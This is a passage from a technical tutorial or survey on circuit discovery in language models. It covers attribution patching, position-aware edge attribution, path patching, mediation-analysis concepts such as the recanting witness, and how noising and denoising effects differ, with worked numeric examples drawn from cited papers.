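The number of possible links is a practical reason to leave some out. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) reports about 593,000 connections for an average prompt of the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, and about 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. Testing them individually would take one patched run per connection for every pair of prompts.

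Attribution patching replaces these runs with an approximation. It assumes that the output measure M responds to each activation along a straight line, whose slope is the gradient at the activation's current value:

estimated effect = (z* − z) · ∇M

Here z is the activation in the run under study, z* is its value in the other run, and ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to z. If patching would raise an activation from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at every position.

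Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to a connection from a component u to a later component v at the same position. It multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient of M with respect to v's input. Automatic methods usually add these scores over all positions and then include the connection everywhere or nowhere. The sum can hide an important connection, as in this example with three connections, A, B and C:

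| Connection | Effects at separate positions | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, −3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The signed sum ranks A last, although A has the largest effect at any single position. It ranks B first, although B has little effect at any position. The sum of absolute values gives the order A, B, C, and the largest absolute value gives A, C, B. All three calculations are correct. If the effects are additive, the signed sum for A correctly predicts that patching A at both positions together changes nothing, but this doesn't mean that A has no effect at either position.

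Haklay and colleagues tested how much summing signed scores over positions changes the ranking of connections, using the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They first ranked all connections by the sum of absolute scores over positions and prompts. They then ranked them by summing signed scores over the positions of each prompt and taking absolute values only when combining prompts. The two lists differed by 17.1 per cent for the top 1 per cent of connections and by 12.1 per cent for the top 10 per cent. As a control, they applied the same calculation to three different subsets of the data, and the lists differed by 3.9 and 2.3 per cent respectively.

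A separate comparison concerned connections like B, which have small effects at many positions. Ranking by the largest absolute value instead of the sum of absolute values changed 17.5 per cent of the connections in the top 1 per cent, against 3.6 per cent in the control, so the choice of calculation mattered more than the choice of prompts. These comparisons show only that the rankings differ. The case for separating positions also needs evidence that the resulting circuits work better.

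### Position-aware edge attribution patching

Haklay and colleagues provide that evidence with position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which scores each connection separately at each position and adds connections between positions. Only attention creates connections between positions, through three vectors. The query at the destination and the key at the source determine how strongly the head attends to the source, and the value at the source determines what the head copies. PEAP treats these as three connections and scores each as follows.

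1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's queries, keys and values.
2. Replace one of these vectors in the run under study with its stored value from the other run.
3. Recalculate the attention weights and the head's output at the destination exactly.
4. Multiply the change in that output by the gradient of M with respect to it.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a source whose value is 1, all other sources have a value of 0, and the gradient is 2. Replacing the source's value with 0 lowers the head's output by 0.8, so the value connection scores −1.6. If replacing the key instead lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.1, the output falls by 0.7 and the key connection scores −1.4. The separate scores distinguish a change in what the head copies from a change in where it attends. Key connections are not independent, however, because the weights must sum to 1, so changing one key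 also changes the weight on every other source.

PEAP builds a circuit starting from the model's output at the last position. It repeatedly adds the connection with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a part already in the circuit. When the circuit reaches a chosen size, PEAP removes every part that has no route back to the input tokens.

Scores from different prompts can be averaged position by position only if each position has the same role in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues therefore introduce schemas, which divide every prompt into the same labelled spans in the same order, with each token in exactly one span. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" forms a span called "subject", which "Black Plague" can fill in another prompt. PEAP adds the scores of all token-level connections between two spans, averages these sums over prompts, and builds the circuit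 from the spans. When the researchers test the circuit on a prompt, they keep all the token-level connections that correspond to the circuit's connections between spans.

The fixed order limits which prompts a schema can cover. The indirect object task needs two schemas, because the indirect object comes first in some prompts and second in others. One schema could cover both orders only by putting both names in a single span, but then the circuit could not distinguish the names. Using two schemas, with a graph for each, is like estimating a separate graph for each regime of a river.

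Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas. It wrote one for each of three groups of five prompts, combined them, and assigned the tokens of each prompt to spans. The procedure restarted if the schema failed on 20 per cent or more of the sampled prompts. In one version, Claude also received a mask marking the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive.

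The tests covered the indirect object task, a task about years, and one about gender bias in pronoun interpretation. The main measure was how often the circuit predicted the same next token as the full model. Position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer connections than circuits that ignore position, by several orders of magnitude on the task about years. Part of this advantage follows from how connections are counted, since a circuit that ignores position must include a copy of each connection at every position, even if the connection matters at only one. The comparison still shows that most of those copies were unnecessary. Schemas that Claude wrote with the mask worked about as well as schemas written by people.

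The task about years also shows the harm in merging too many positions. A prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" requires an ending later than 41. People, and Claude with the mask, put the first two and last two digits of the starting year in separate spans. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span, and the smaller circuits agreed with the model less often.

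Effects can still cancel when schemas are used, because PEAP adds signed scores within each span and averages them over prompts. Connection A's effects of +3 and −3, for example, cancel if they fall inside the same pair of spans or occur in different prompts. A long span with a score near zero may therefore contain large effects.

### Gradient estimates as measurements with error

An estimate from a gradient can contain error, like any measurement. Runge illustrates the effect of measurement error with a variable Z that drives both X and Y. When he adds strong noise to the recorded values of Z, the links from Z disappear. A false link from X to Y also appears, because conditioning on the noisy Z no longer removes the association that Z causes between X and Y.

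Errors in gradient estimates are not random in this way, so repeating the calculation for the same two prompts gives the same wrong answer. Adding prompts helps only if their errors differ. AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses components with large effects.

The more common problem in their tests on factual recall was saturated attention. When only one key changes, the head's weight on that source is an S-shaped function of its score. If the score, relative to the competing sources, falls from 6 in the clean run to −2 in the corrupted run, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of 0.88. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient gives an estimated fall of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, which misses about 98 per cent of the change.

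Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. PEAP also recalculates the weights for queries and keys, so it avoids this error within the head it patches, but not in any later head that takes the result as input.

The other problem arises when a component's effects along different routes nearly cancel. If they are +10 and −9, the true total is 1, but overestimating the size of the second by 10 per cent gives a total of 0.1. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which runs the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the stream, and then averages the absolute estimates. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because the near-cancellation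 depended on the particular pair.

Researchers use even the corrected estimates only to decide which components to test first. Patching the components with the highest estimates exposes any that scored highly by mistake. To look for components the estimates missed, they patch random subsets of the rest and calculate an upper limit on the largest remaining effect. This limit assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up.

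Attribution patching found the important components with less computation than every alternative tested, in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the corrections improved it further. The tests used small components, such as single neurons and the queries, keys and values of single heads. Replacing a whole residual-stream vector is a larger change, so a linear approximation may be poor. A heat map of the residual stream has few enough cells to compute each one with real patching instead.

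Later results suggest that gradients are a poor basis for deciding exactly which connections to keep. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits from ACDC, which removes connections one at a time by real patching, with circuits of the same size made of the connections with the highest gradient scores. They averaged the gradient over ten steps between the two runs, which reduces errors like the one in the attention example. In the four larger Pythia models, the gradient-based circuits still reached only 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, against 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC. Errors in the gradient may explain only part of this gap, because connections chosen by rank may not form complete routes.

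### What an average over positions or samples can hide

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked how much their scores depended on summing over positions. They had extracted separate circuits for prompts made of rare tokens and prompts made of common tokens. To test whether these circuits used the same connections at different positions, they calculated a gradient score for each connection at each position in all five models.

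At the 17 positions where the clean and corrupted prompts were still identical, every score was exactly zero, as it must be if the code is correct. Summing signed scores over positions cancelled 7 to 13 per cent of their total absolute size. This is not directly comparable to the 17.1 per cent reported by Haklay and colleagues, which is the share of top connections that changed. Cancellation may have been limited because the last position held 64 to 74 per cent of the total absolute score.

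For connections that two circuits shared, scores were spread over positions in almost the same way whether the prompts used rare or common tokens, though the small difference was statistically clear. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether a circuit restricted to particular positions for rare tokens would also work for common ones, so they do not conclude that the model processes the two differently.

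Averaging the output over samples can completely hide a position's effect. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* patched one token at a time while the model predicted a × b + c from a table. With one row to predict (265 tokens), patching the final token, which stands for the missing answer, gave 100 per cent recovery, and patching any other token had a negligible effect. With 64 rows to predict (328 tokens), no token gave a valid recovery score at any layer. The paper concludes that patching by position cannot localise the computation when the output is an average over samples.

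The result does not show that the computation itself is spread out. Each additional row adds one token. If each of the 64 predictions depended entirely on its own token, patching one token would restore only one prediction. With equal gaps between the clean and corrupted predictions, that is 1.6 per cent of the average gap. Patching each row's token and measuring that row's prediction would test for this dependence directly.

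The average gap can also be too small to use. In the study's other task, which squares the sum of 50 features, random noise raised some predictions and lowered others, so the average gap was only about −0.05. Shifting ten of the features by a fixed amount produced a gap of −1.81. A patch that moves the average by 0.02 towards the clean value would score 40 per cent with the smaller gap and about 1 per cent with the larger. Some recovery scores with random noise looked large, but they changed with the random seed, and the study treats them as uninformative.

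### A procedure for choosing and reporting positions

These problems suggest the following procedure for a new task.

1. Assign every token a role before patching. Give a separate role to each token that differs between the prompts, to the last token, and to any token that a head might plausibly read. Merge only the others.
2. Divide the prompts into groups in which the roles come in the same order, and draw a graph for each group. Pool the groups only if their graphs agree.
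3. Patch the residual stream for every role at every layer. If this costs too much, begin with every second or third layer and fill in the layers around each transfer. Patch all omitted positions together at each tested layer, and report that score as well.
4. Use gradients to decide which connections to test first, recalculating attention weights exactly. Then patch the highest-scoring connections, along with random subsets of the rest.
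5. Measure each patch on the output of the prompt or sample it belongs to, and average afterwards. Report the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs, and use the unscaled change wherever that gap is close to zero.
6. Keep the sign of the effect at each position. When a single number is necessary, report the signed sum, the sum of absolute values and the largest absolute value together.
7. Split the spans with the highest scores into single tokens and patch them again. Do the same for a few long spans with scores near zero, where opposite effects may have cancelled.
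8. For each link in the final graph, state the two roles, the number of tokens in each, the range of distances between them across the prompts, and the layers tested. Choose the roles and spans on one set of prompts and report the scores from another.

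## Tracing a route between two positions

Two components can both score highly when patched even if neither feeds the other, as in the earlier parallel model. Noising was enough to distinguish that model from a chain, but sometimes single patches cannot show the difference in either direction. Let U be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and compare two models, each with an early component A and a later component B:

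separate: A = U, B = U, Y = A + B

connected: A = U, B = (A + U) / 2, Y = A / 2 + B + U / 2

In both models, Y is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising either component lowers Y to 1, and denoising either raises it to 1. Patching one component at a time therefore gives the same results in both models, although A feeds B only in the second.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar ambiguity. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A and boosts or dampens A's signal. A and B matter in both cases, so researchers have to patch the connections to tell the two cases apart.

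### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace a route between two positions. It changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of an attention head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt again, with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Let the MLPs and layer normalisation respond.
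3. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let all later layers respond.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the clean run.

In the connected model, setting A to 0 while U stays at 1 gives B = 0.5. The last run restores A to 1 and keeps B at 0.5, so Y is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The link from A to B therefore accounts for a drop of 0.5 in Y. In the separate model, B does not change, so Y stays at 2.

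Wang and colleagues took their corrupted activations from prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the shops, Carol gave the bag to". These prompts have no repeated name and no single right answer. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs.

### What counts as direct

Wang and colleagues call an effect direct if it reaches the receiver without passing through another attention head. It may still pass through MLPs. The following model shows how much this matters:

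P = A, R = A + P, Y = R + A

A is the sender, R is the receiver, and P lies between them. When A is 1, Y is 3. If P is a head, the second step freezes it at 1, so R falls to 1 and the final run gives Y = 2. If P is an MLP, it falls to 0 with A, so R also falls to 0 and the final run gives Y = 1. The direct effect is therefore 1 if P is a head and 2 if P is an MLP, although the equations are identical. In GPT-2 small, four MLPs lie between a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 7, and an arrow between these heads may depend on any of them.

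Layer normalisation rescales the whole residual stream, so changing the sender's output can also change how strongly every other component's output affects the receiver.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalise the method to any set of routes from input to output. They redraw the network so that each route has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream, the output is

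G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

and the redrawn version has four separate inputs:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose f₀ copies its input, f₁ squares its input, and x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The clean output is 6. Corrupting x₃ alone, which changes only what f₀ passes to f₁, lowers the output to 3. Noising f₀ everywhere also corrupts x₁ and lowers the output to 2.

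In this version "direct" has no fixed meaning, because the researcher states exactly which routes matter. Researchers have to describe routes in groups because there are too many to list individually. GPT-2 small, for example, has 24 attention and MLP blocks, and a route can pass through or skip each one, which gives about 16.8 million routes before distinguishing heads or positions.

The two versions also test different claims. Wang and colleagues corrupt one connection and look for a drop in performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupt every route that should be unimportant under a hypothesis and check for any change. If nothing changes, the remaining routes are sufficient, but the hypothesis may still omit others that contribute. For example, if a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, a hypothesis that includes any majority of them will pass the test, even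 if it leaves out the rest.

The direction of patching also affects how many routes a researcher needs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Denoising the routes from "Nobel" into the head and from "Peace" into the neuron restores the answer. When noising, the researcher must leave three connections clean, because the head's output must also reach the neuron.

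Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied their method to induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the simplest account, an induction head takes its query and value straight from the token embeddings, and its key from a previous token head. They scored each account from 0 per cent, which is as inaccurate as assuming the induction heads do nothing, to 100 per cent, which matches the model's loss on every example. The simplest account scored 28.2 per cent. Letting all the first-layer heads pass on information from the same few tokens raised the score to 48.6 per cent. The simplest account had largely the right positions but included too few components. Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, which creates a second copy of the token that the induction heads use.

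Two further changes, both involving more positions, raised the score. Including a few earlier tokens brought it to 55.2 per cent, and also accounting for one head's tendency to repeat earlier words regardless of what preceded them brought it to 73.5 per cent.

### The indirect object graph, traced backwards

Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver and tested every head at END. Corrupting the direct paths from three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused large drops in the logit difference, and the researchers called these heads name movers.

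They then took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. They did not trace the name movers' values, because the weights seemed to copy whatever name a head read. They also left out the keys, reasoning that the indirect object comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. The arrows into these keys and values are therefore missing because of these arguments, not because patching ruled them out.

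The values mattered most for the S-inhibition heads. Four heads at S2 clearly affected these values, and Wang and colleagues used attention patterns to divide the four into two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. They then traced the induction heads' keys at S1+1 back to two previous token heads. The arrows in the resulting diagram are supported by different kinds of evidence.

| Arrow | Main evidence |
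|---|---|
| S1 → previous token heads at S1+1 | Attention pattern |
| Previous token heads at S1+1 → induction heads at S2 | Path patching into keys |
| S1 → duplicate token heads at S2 | Attention pattern |
| Duplicate token and induction heads at S2 → S-inhibition heads at END | Path patching into values |
| S-inhibition heads → name movers, both at END | Path patching into queries |
| IO → name movers at END | Attention pattern and a test of the weights |
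| Name movers → output | Path patching |

All three arrows that start at a name are based on attention patterns. The arrow from IO has the best additional support. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote that name to the output, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues also applied each name mover's weights to the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP. The name was among the top five predictions in more than 95 per cent of samples, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

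This test shows what the heads would copy from an early version of the stream, but by layer 9 other heads may have added something to that position. Corrupting only the route from the name's embedding into the name movers' values would test the arrow more directly. The arrow from S1 to the duplicate token heads has less support. Wang and colleagues checked that these heads also attend to repeated tokens in random text, but did not have time to examine their weights.

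A single arrow can also combine opposing effects. The duplicate token heads affect both the keys and the values of the S-inhibition heads, but with opposite signs. An arrow from S2 to END that does not distinguish keys from values would hide this.

Path patching doesn't show what an arrow carries. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares how models process different languages, notes that path patching by itself only identifies important heads. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that changed the names, their order, or both. The logit difference was approximately

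2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal is 1 if it matches the original prompt and −1 if the new prompt reverses it, and the name signal is 0 if the names are unrelated. The heads therefore mainly carry information about where the repeated name first occurred. Reversing the position signal alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99.

### The recanting witness

Medical researchers also want to separate the routes by which a treatment works. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, use the example of a trial that helps smokers to quit. Quitting may prevent heart attacks partly by preventing high blood pressure and partly in other ways. Let 1 stand for quitting and 0 for continuing to smoke. M(a) is a person's blood pressure under option a, and Y(a, m) is the outcome under option a with blood pressure m.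 Researchers distinguish three effects:

controlled direct effect = average of Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

natural direct effect = average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = average of Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The controlled direct effect holds everyone's blood pressure at the same value, while the natural direct effect sets it, for each person who quits, to what it would have been if they had kept smoking. No trial can observe this second combination, because the same person would have to quit and continue smoking at the same time.

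A researcher can run a model on both prompts, so this obstacle does not arise. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that denoising a component measures its natural indirect effect, with the corrupted prompt as 0 and the clean prompt as 1. Noising measures Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), which differs from the natural indirect effect if the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

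In a trial, researchers can sometimes work out a natural effect by combining averages from separate experiments. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, show when this fails. Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for pneumonia and painkillers for headaches. AZT, pneumonia and both medicines affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

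Suppose we ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had never received AZT. Pneumonia must then have two values at once, the value with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the value without AZT for its effect on antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because it takes different values on different paths. It lies both on a path whose effect we want to include and on one whose effect we want to exclude. The same question about painkillers has no recanting witness, since every path from headaches to survival goes through painkillers.

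Avin and colleagues prove that even a complete set of experiments cannot determine a path effect if there is a recanting witness. Their proof uses two models that no experiment can distinguish. Both contain three equally common types of people, and a variable R that depends on treatment:

| Type | Model 1: R untreated | Model 1: R treated | Model 2: R untreated | Model 2: R treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
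| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, R is 1 for two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people. If R affects an outcome by two routes, an intervention can send the untreated value along one route and the treated value along the other. Suppose the outcome is 0 only if both routes carry 0 and a fair coin gives 0. In Model 1, nobody has R = 0 under both conditions, so the outcome is never 0. In Model 2, one third of people do, so the outcome is 0 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

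One exception is linear models, where Avin and colleagues note that researchers can identify such effects. Robins and colleagues suggest dividing the treatment itself into components. If a pill had two ingredients that acted by different routes, for example, a future trial could give patients either ingredient alone.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component in a transformer. The stream that a head reads also continues past the head to later layers. To isolate the route through the head, the same stream must have its corrupted value where the head reads it and its clean value where it bypasses the head. Path patching adds another witness, the sender's output, which must be corrupted for the receiver and clean for everything else.

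These conflicting values are easy to produce in a network because a researcher can set each connection separately. In the network with f₀ and f₁, corrupting x₃ but not x₁ makes f₀ pass 0 to f₁ and 1 to the output. The program computes f₀ twice. The researcher also knows both values for every prompt, whereas in a trial researchers observe only one value for each person. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore describe their method as a deterministic version of the path-specific effect.

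The number this produces is exact, but how it relates to normal processing is open to interpretation. In the same network, noising the four routes one at a time lowers the output by 1, 1, 3 and 3, for a total of 8. Denoising them one at a time raises it by 1 each, for a total of 4. The difference between the clean and corrupted outputs is 6. A route's share depends on what the other routes carry during the test, so a researcher should report what they carried as part of the result. As with other patches, the receiver may also get a combination of inputs that no ordinary prompt produces.

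### How attention weights couple positions

A patch at one position can change how much another position contributes, even if nothing passes between them. A head turns its attention scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight of position j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

Attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head at END has equal scores for IO and S1, so each has a weight of 0.5. If a patch raises the score for S1 by ln 3, the weight on S1 rises to 3/4 and the weight on IO falls to 1/4. IO's contribution halves, although its score, key and value are unchanged. Raising both scores by ln 3 would have no effect, because only the differences between scores matter.

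Now suppose that the value at IO is 1 and the value at S1 is 0. The patch lowers the head's output from 0.5 to 0.25, although the value at S1 adds nothing to the output before or after the patch. An arrow from S1 to END would be correct because the key at S1 affects the head, but the head doesn't copy anything from S1.

The S-inhibition heads depend on this coupling. When Wang and colleagues corrupted the path from all four heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO. In the clean run, the S-inhibition heads therefore help the model copy the right name by reducing the name movers' attention to the wrong one.

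Patching keys and values separately, as position-aware edge attribution patching does, shows which kind of influence a position has.

### Tracing attention without patching

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) uses the structure of attention scores to trace a circuit from a single run, without a corrupted prompt. An earlier study, *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), built a graph for the indirect object task in which every link was a direct effect of one head on a later head's attention score.

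A summary of the method, Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, sets out the problem. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest part of the stream, without which it would not have done so. They begin by splitting the head's attention score into separate channels:

score = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

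Here x_d and x_s are the streams at the destination and source. The vectors uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ come from a singular value decomposition of the head's query and key weights. Usually only a few channels contribute much to the score. Because each stream is a sum of embeddings and the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, the score also divides exactly into contributions from individual components.

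Franco and Crovella accounted for softmax by comparing each attention score with the average of the other scores. This keeps the calculation linear but can be misleading. If the scores are 2, 5, −5 and −5, the first exceeds the average of the others by about 3.7, yet its attention weight is only 0.05 because softmax gives nearly all the weight to the second.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) therefore use the actual attention weights. They treat each combination of component and channel as a possible signal and rank the signals using gradients. They then remove the highest-ranked signals one by one, recalculating the attention weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for each earlier head in the trace produces a circuit for one prompt. On the indirect object task, the average number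 of links fell from 639 with the older method to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

Unlike the arrows of path patching, these links explain only why a head attended to a position, not what it copied from there. The method therefore cannot trace the connection from S2 to the S-inhibition heads, which Wang and colleagues traced through values. It includes MLPs as senders but does not trace what caused their output, so "direct" has a narrower meaning than in Wang and colleagues' version.

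The method also removes signals, whereas path patching replaces them. It can therefore find signals that both prompts in a patching experiment would share, such as those that make a head attend to the first token when no other position has useful information. But it tests for effects on the attention weight, and a head can attend to a position without affecting the answer. Franco and colleagues separately tested effects on the model's performance in the indirect object task and found that removing selected signals often changed it.

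The method produces a circuit for each prompt, so it can reveal differences that averaging over prompts would hide. The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups by the order of the names. When the indirect object came second, as in the shops sentence, several heads marked it with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 6 in layer 8, an S-inhibition head, wrote the same signal at END, and head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, attended to the match. When the indirect object came first, the same name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

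The labels are only suggestive because a language model both wrote and judged them, but the grouping does not depend on them. Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders, so the arrow they drew from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers may combine two different signals. Path patching each order separately would show whether the same heads matter in both, and swapping the signals between orders would show whether their content differs.

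## Links that single patches miss or distort

Path patching can separate two routes from one component to the output, but researchers usually use single patches to decide what to path-patch. A single patch can have no effect even when both routes exist, so a null result does not prove that a link is absent. In Runge's cancelling system, raising X from 0 to 1 adds 0.36 to Z through Y and subtracts 0.36 directly, so Z does not change. Lowering X from 1 to 0 does not change Z either, so noising and denoising would both miss X.

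The researcher can find these links with two further measurements. Recording Y while patching X shows that Y changes by 0.6, and holding Y fixed while patching X isolates the direct effect of −0.36.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a similar structure with an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Mueller therefore recommends keeping some components that affect later components without measurably affecting the output. An earlier graph of how Pythia 70M continues numbered lists contained an important feature with nothing leading into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, and found a chain from features for single numbers, through features for lists of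 numbers, to features for increasing lists.

Averaging over prompts can also make effects cancel even when they don't cancel within any single prompt. In another of Runge's examples, Y is 1 if exactly one of two binary variables is 1. When 0 and 1 are equally likely for both, neither variable alone gives any information about Y, although together they determine it. Intervening does reveal the links, because changing either variable always changes Y. But raising the first variable from 0 to 1 raises Y when the second is 0 and lowers it when the second is 1, so over many prompts the average effect is 0, although the average absolute effect is 1.

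### Cancellation that models learn

Training does not choose weights at random, so we can't assume that their effects never cancel exactly just because random coefficients almost never do. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream at the same token, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors from neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones). If the two vectors are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first. OLMo 7B learned this pattern during training. It was absent after 5 per cent of training, began to appear by 21 per cent, and then grew stronger.

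The next layer's opposition also depends on how much the earlier layer contributes. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution before the next layer read it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction instead, most clearly in early layers. They also calculated how the next layer responds to a small change in each direction. In the directions where the earlier layer wrote most, the responses clustered around −1 and +0.5. A response of −1 means that the next layer adds −Δ when its input changes by Δ, which cancels the change at that position.

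If two prompts differ in such a direction, patching the earlier layer's output can have an effect only through components that read the difference before it disappears, such as a head at a later position. Near-cancellation is therefore an ordinary risk in these models. The study used general text and did not score patches on a task, so it doesn't show how many real links patching has missed. It also found no such pattern in GPT-2, so the oddities of the indirect object circuit need another explanation.

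### AND and OR arrangements

Single patches can also fail when nothing cancels. Suppose positions A and B each carry the same fact, with value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A later head might need only one copy (OR), need both (AND), or average them.

| Run | OR: Y = max(A, B) | AND: Y = min(A, B) | Average: Y = (A + B) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A noised | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
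| Clean, with A and B noised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted, with A and B denoised | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Patching B alone gives the same results as patching A alone. A noising heat map therefore shows no effect at either position in the OR model, and a denoising heat map shows no effect at either position in the AND model. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that redundant heads in a transformer behave like the OR model and heads that depend on earlier heads like the AND model.

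Patching in both directions finds A and B in all three models, but it can miss positions that matter. Suppose three positions each carry a copy of the fact, and Y is 1 if at least two of them are 1. Noising one position leaves two clean copies, so Y stays at 1. Denoising one leaves two corrupted copies, so Y stays at 0. All three positions look irrelevant in both directions, although patching any two of them together flips Y.

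### The interaction between a component and the rest of the model

Noising and denoising the same component differ only in what the rest of the model is doing. Write Y(r, m) for the output when the rest of the model runs on prompt r and the component's activation comes from prompt m, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

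Subtracting the second from the first gives

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

and so

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

For A, this gives 0 = 1 − 1 in the OR model, 1 = 0 + 1 in the AND model, and 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 in the average. A positive interaction means the component contributes more to the output when the rest of the model is clean. An interaction can be strong enough to reverse an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study that linked alcohol to more infections with a stomach bacterium in younger people and to fewer in older people.

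The names of these effects vary. Judea Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the denoising effect, which Tyler VanderWeele calls the "pure indirect effect". VanderWeele uses "natural indirect effect" for the noising effect, as do Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Two papers can therefore report different quantities under the same name. Stating the direction of the patch avoids this confusion.

The equation is simple arithmetic, so it holds for every component and every pair of prompts. The size of the interaction depends on the model and the prompts. Any component can have one, because the residual stream also carries information past the component, the bypass that creates a recanting witness. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B the same difference for everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

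|interaction| ≤ |δ_M| × |δ_B| × maximum curvature

where curvature measures how far the later layers depart from a straight-line response. For example, suppose the later layers square the sum of the component's output and the bypass, and both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The four outputs are then 4, 1, 1 and 0. Noising has an effect of 3, denoising has an effect of 1, and the interaction is 2, which equals 1 × 1 × 2 because the curvature of a square is 2. Halving both differences cuts the interaction to a quarter, or 0.5. If the later layers respond in a straight line, the interaction is zero however far apart the prompts are.

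The responses in Runge's cancelling system are all linear, so its interaction is zero. Noising and denoising also both have zero effect. Agreement between them shows that the component's effect does not depend on the rest of the model, but it can't rule out cancellation.

### How much the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its noising effect and again by its denoising effect, on five tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

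| Task and contrast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, with one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object task, with the names swapped | 0.919 |
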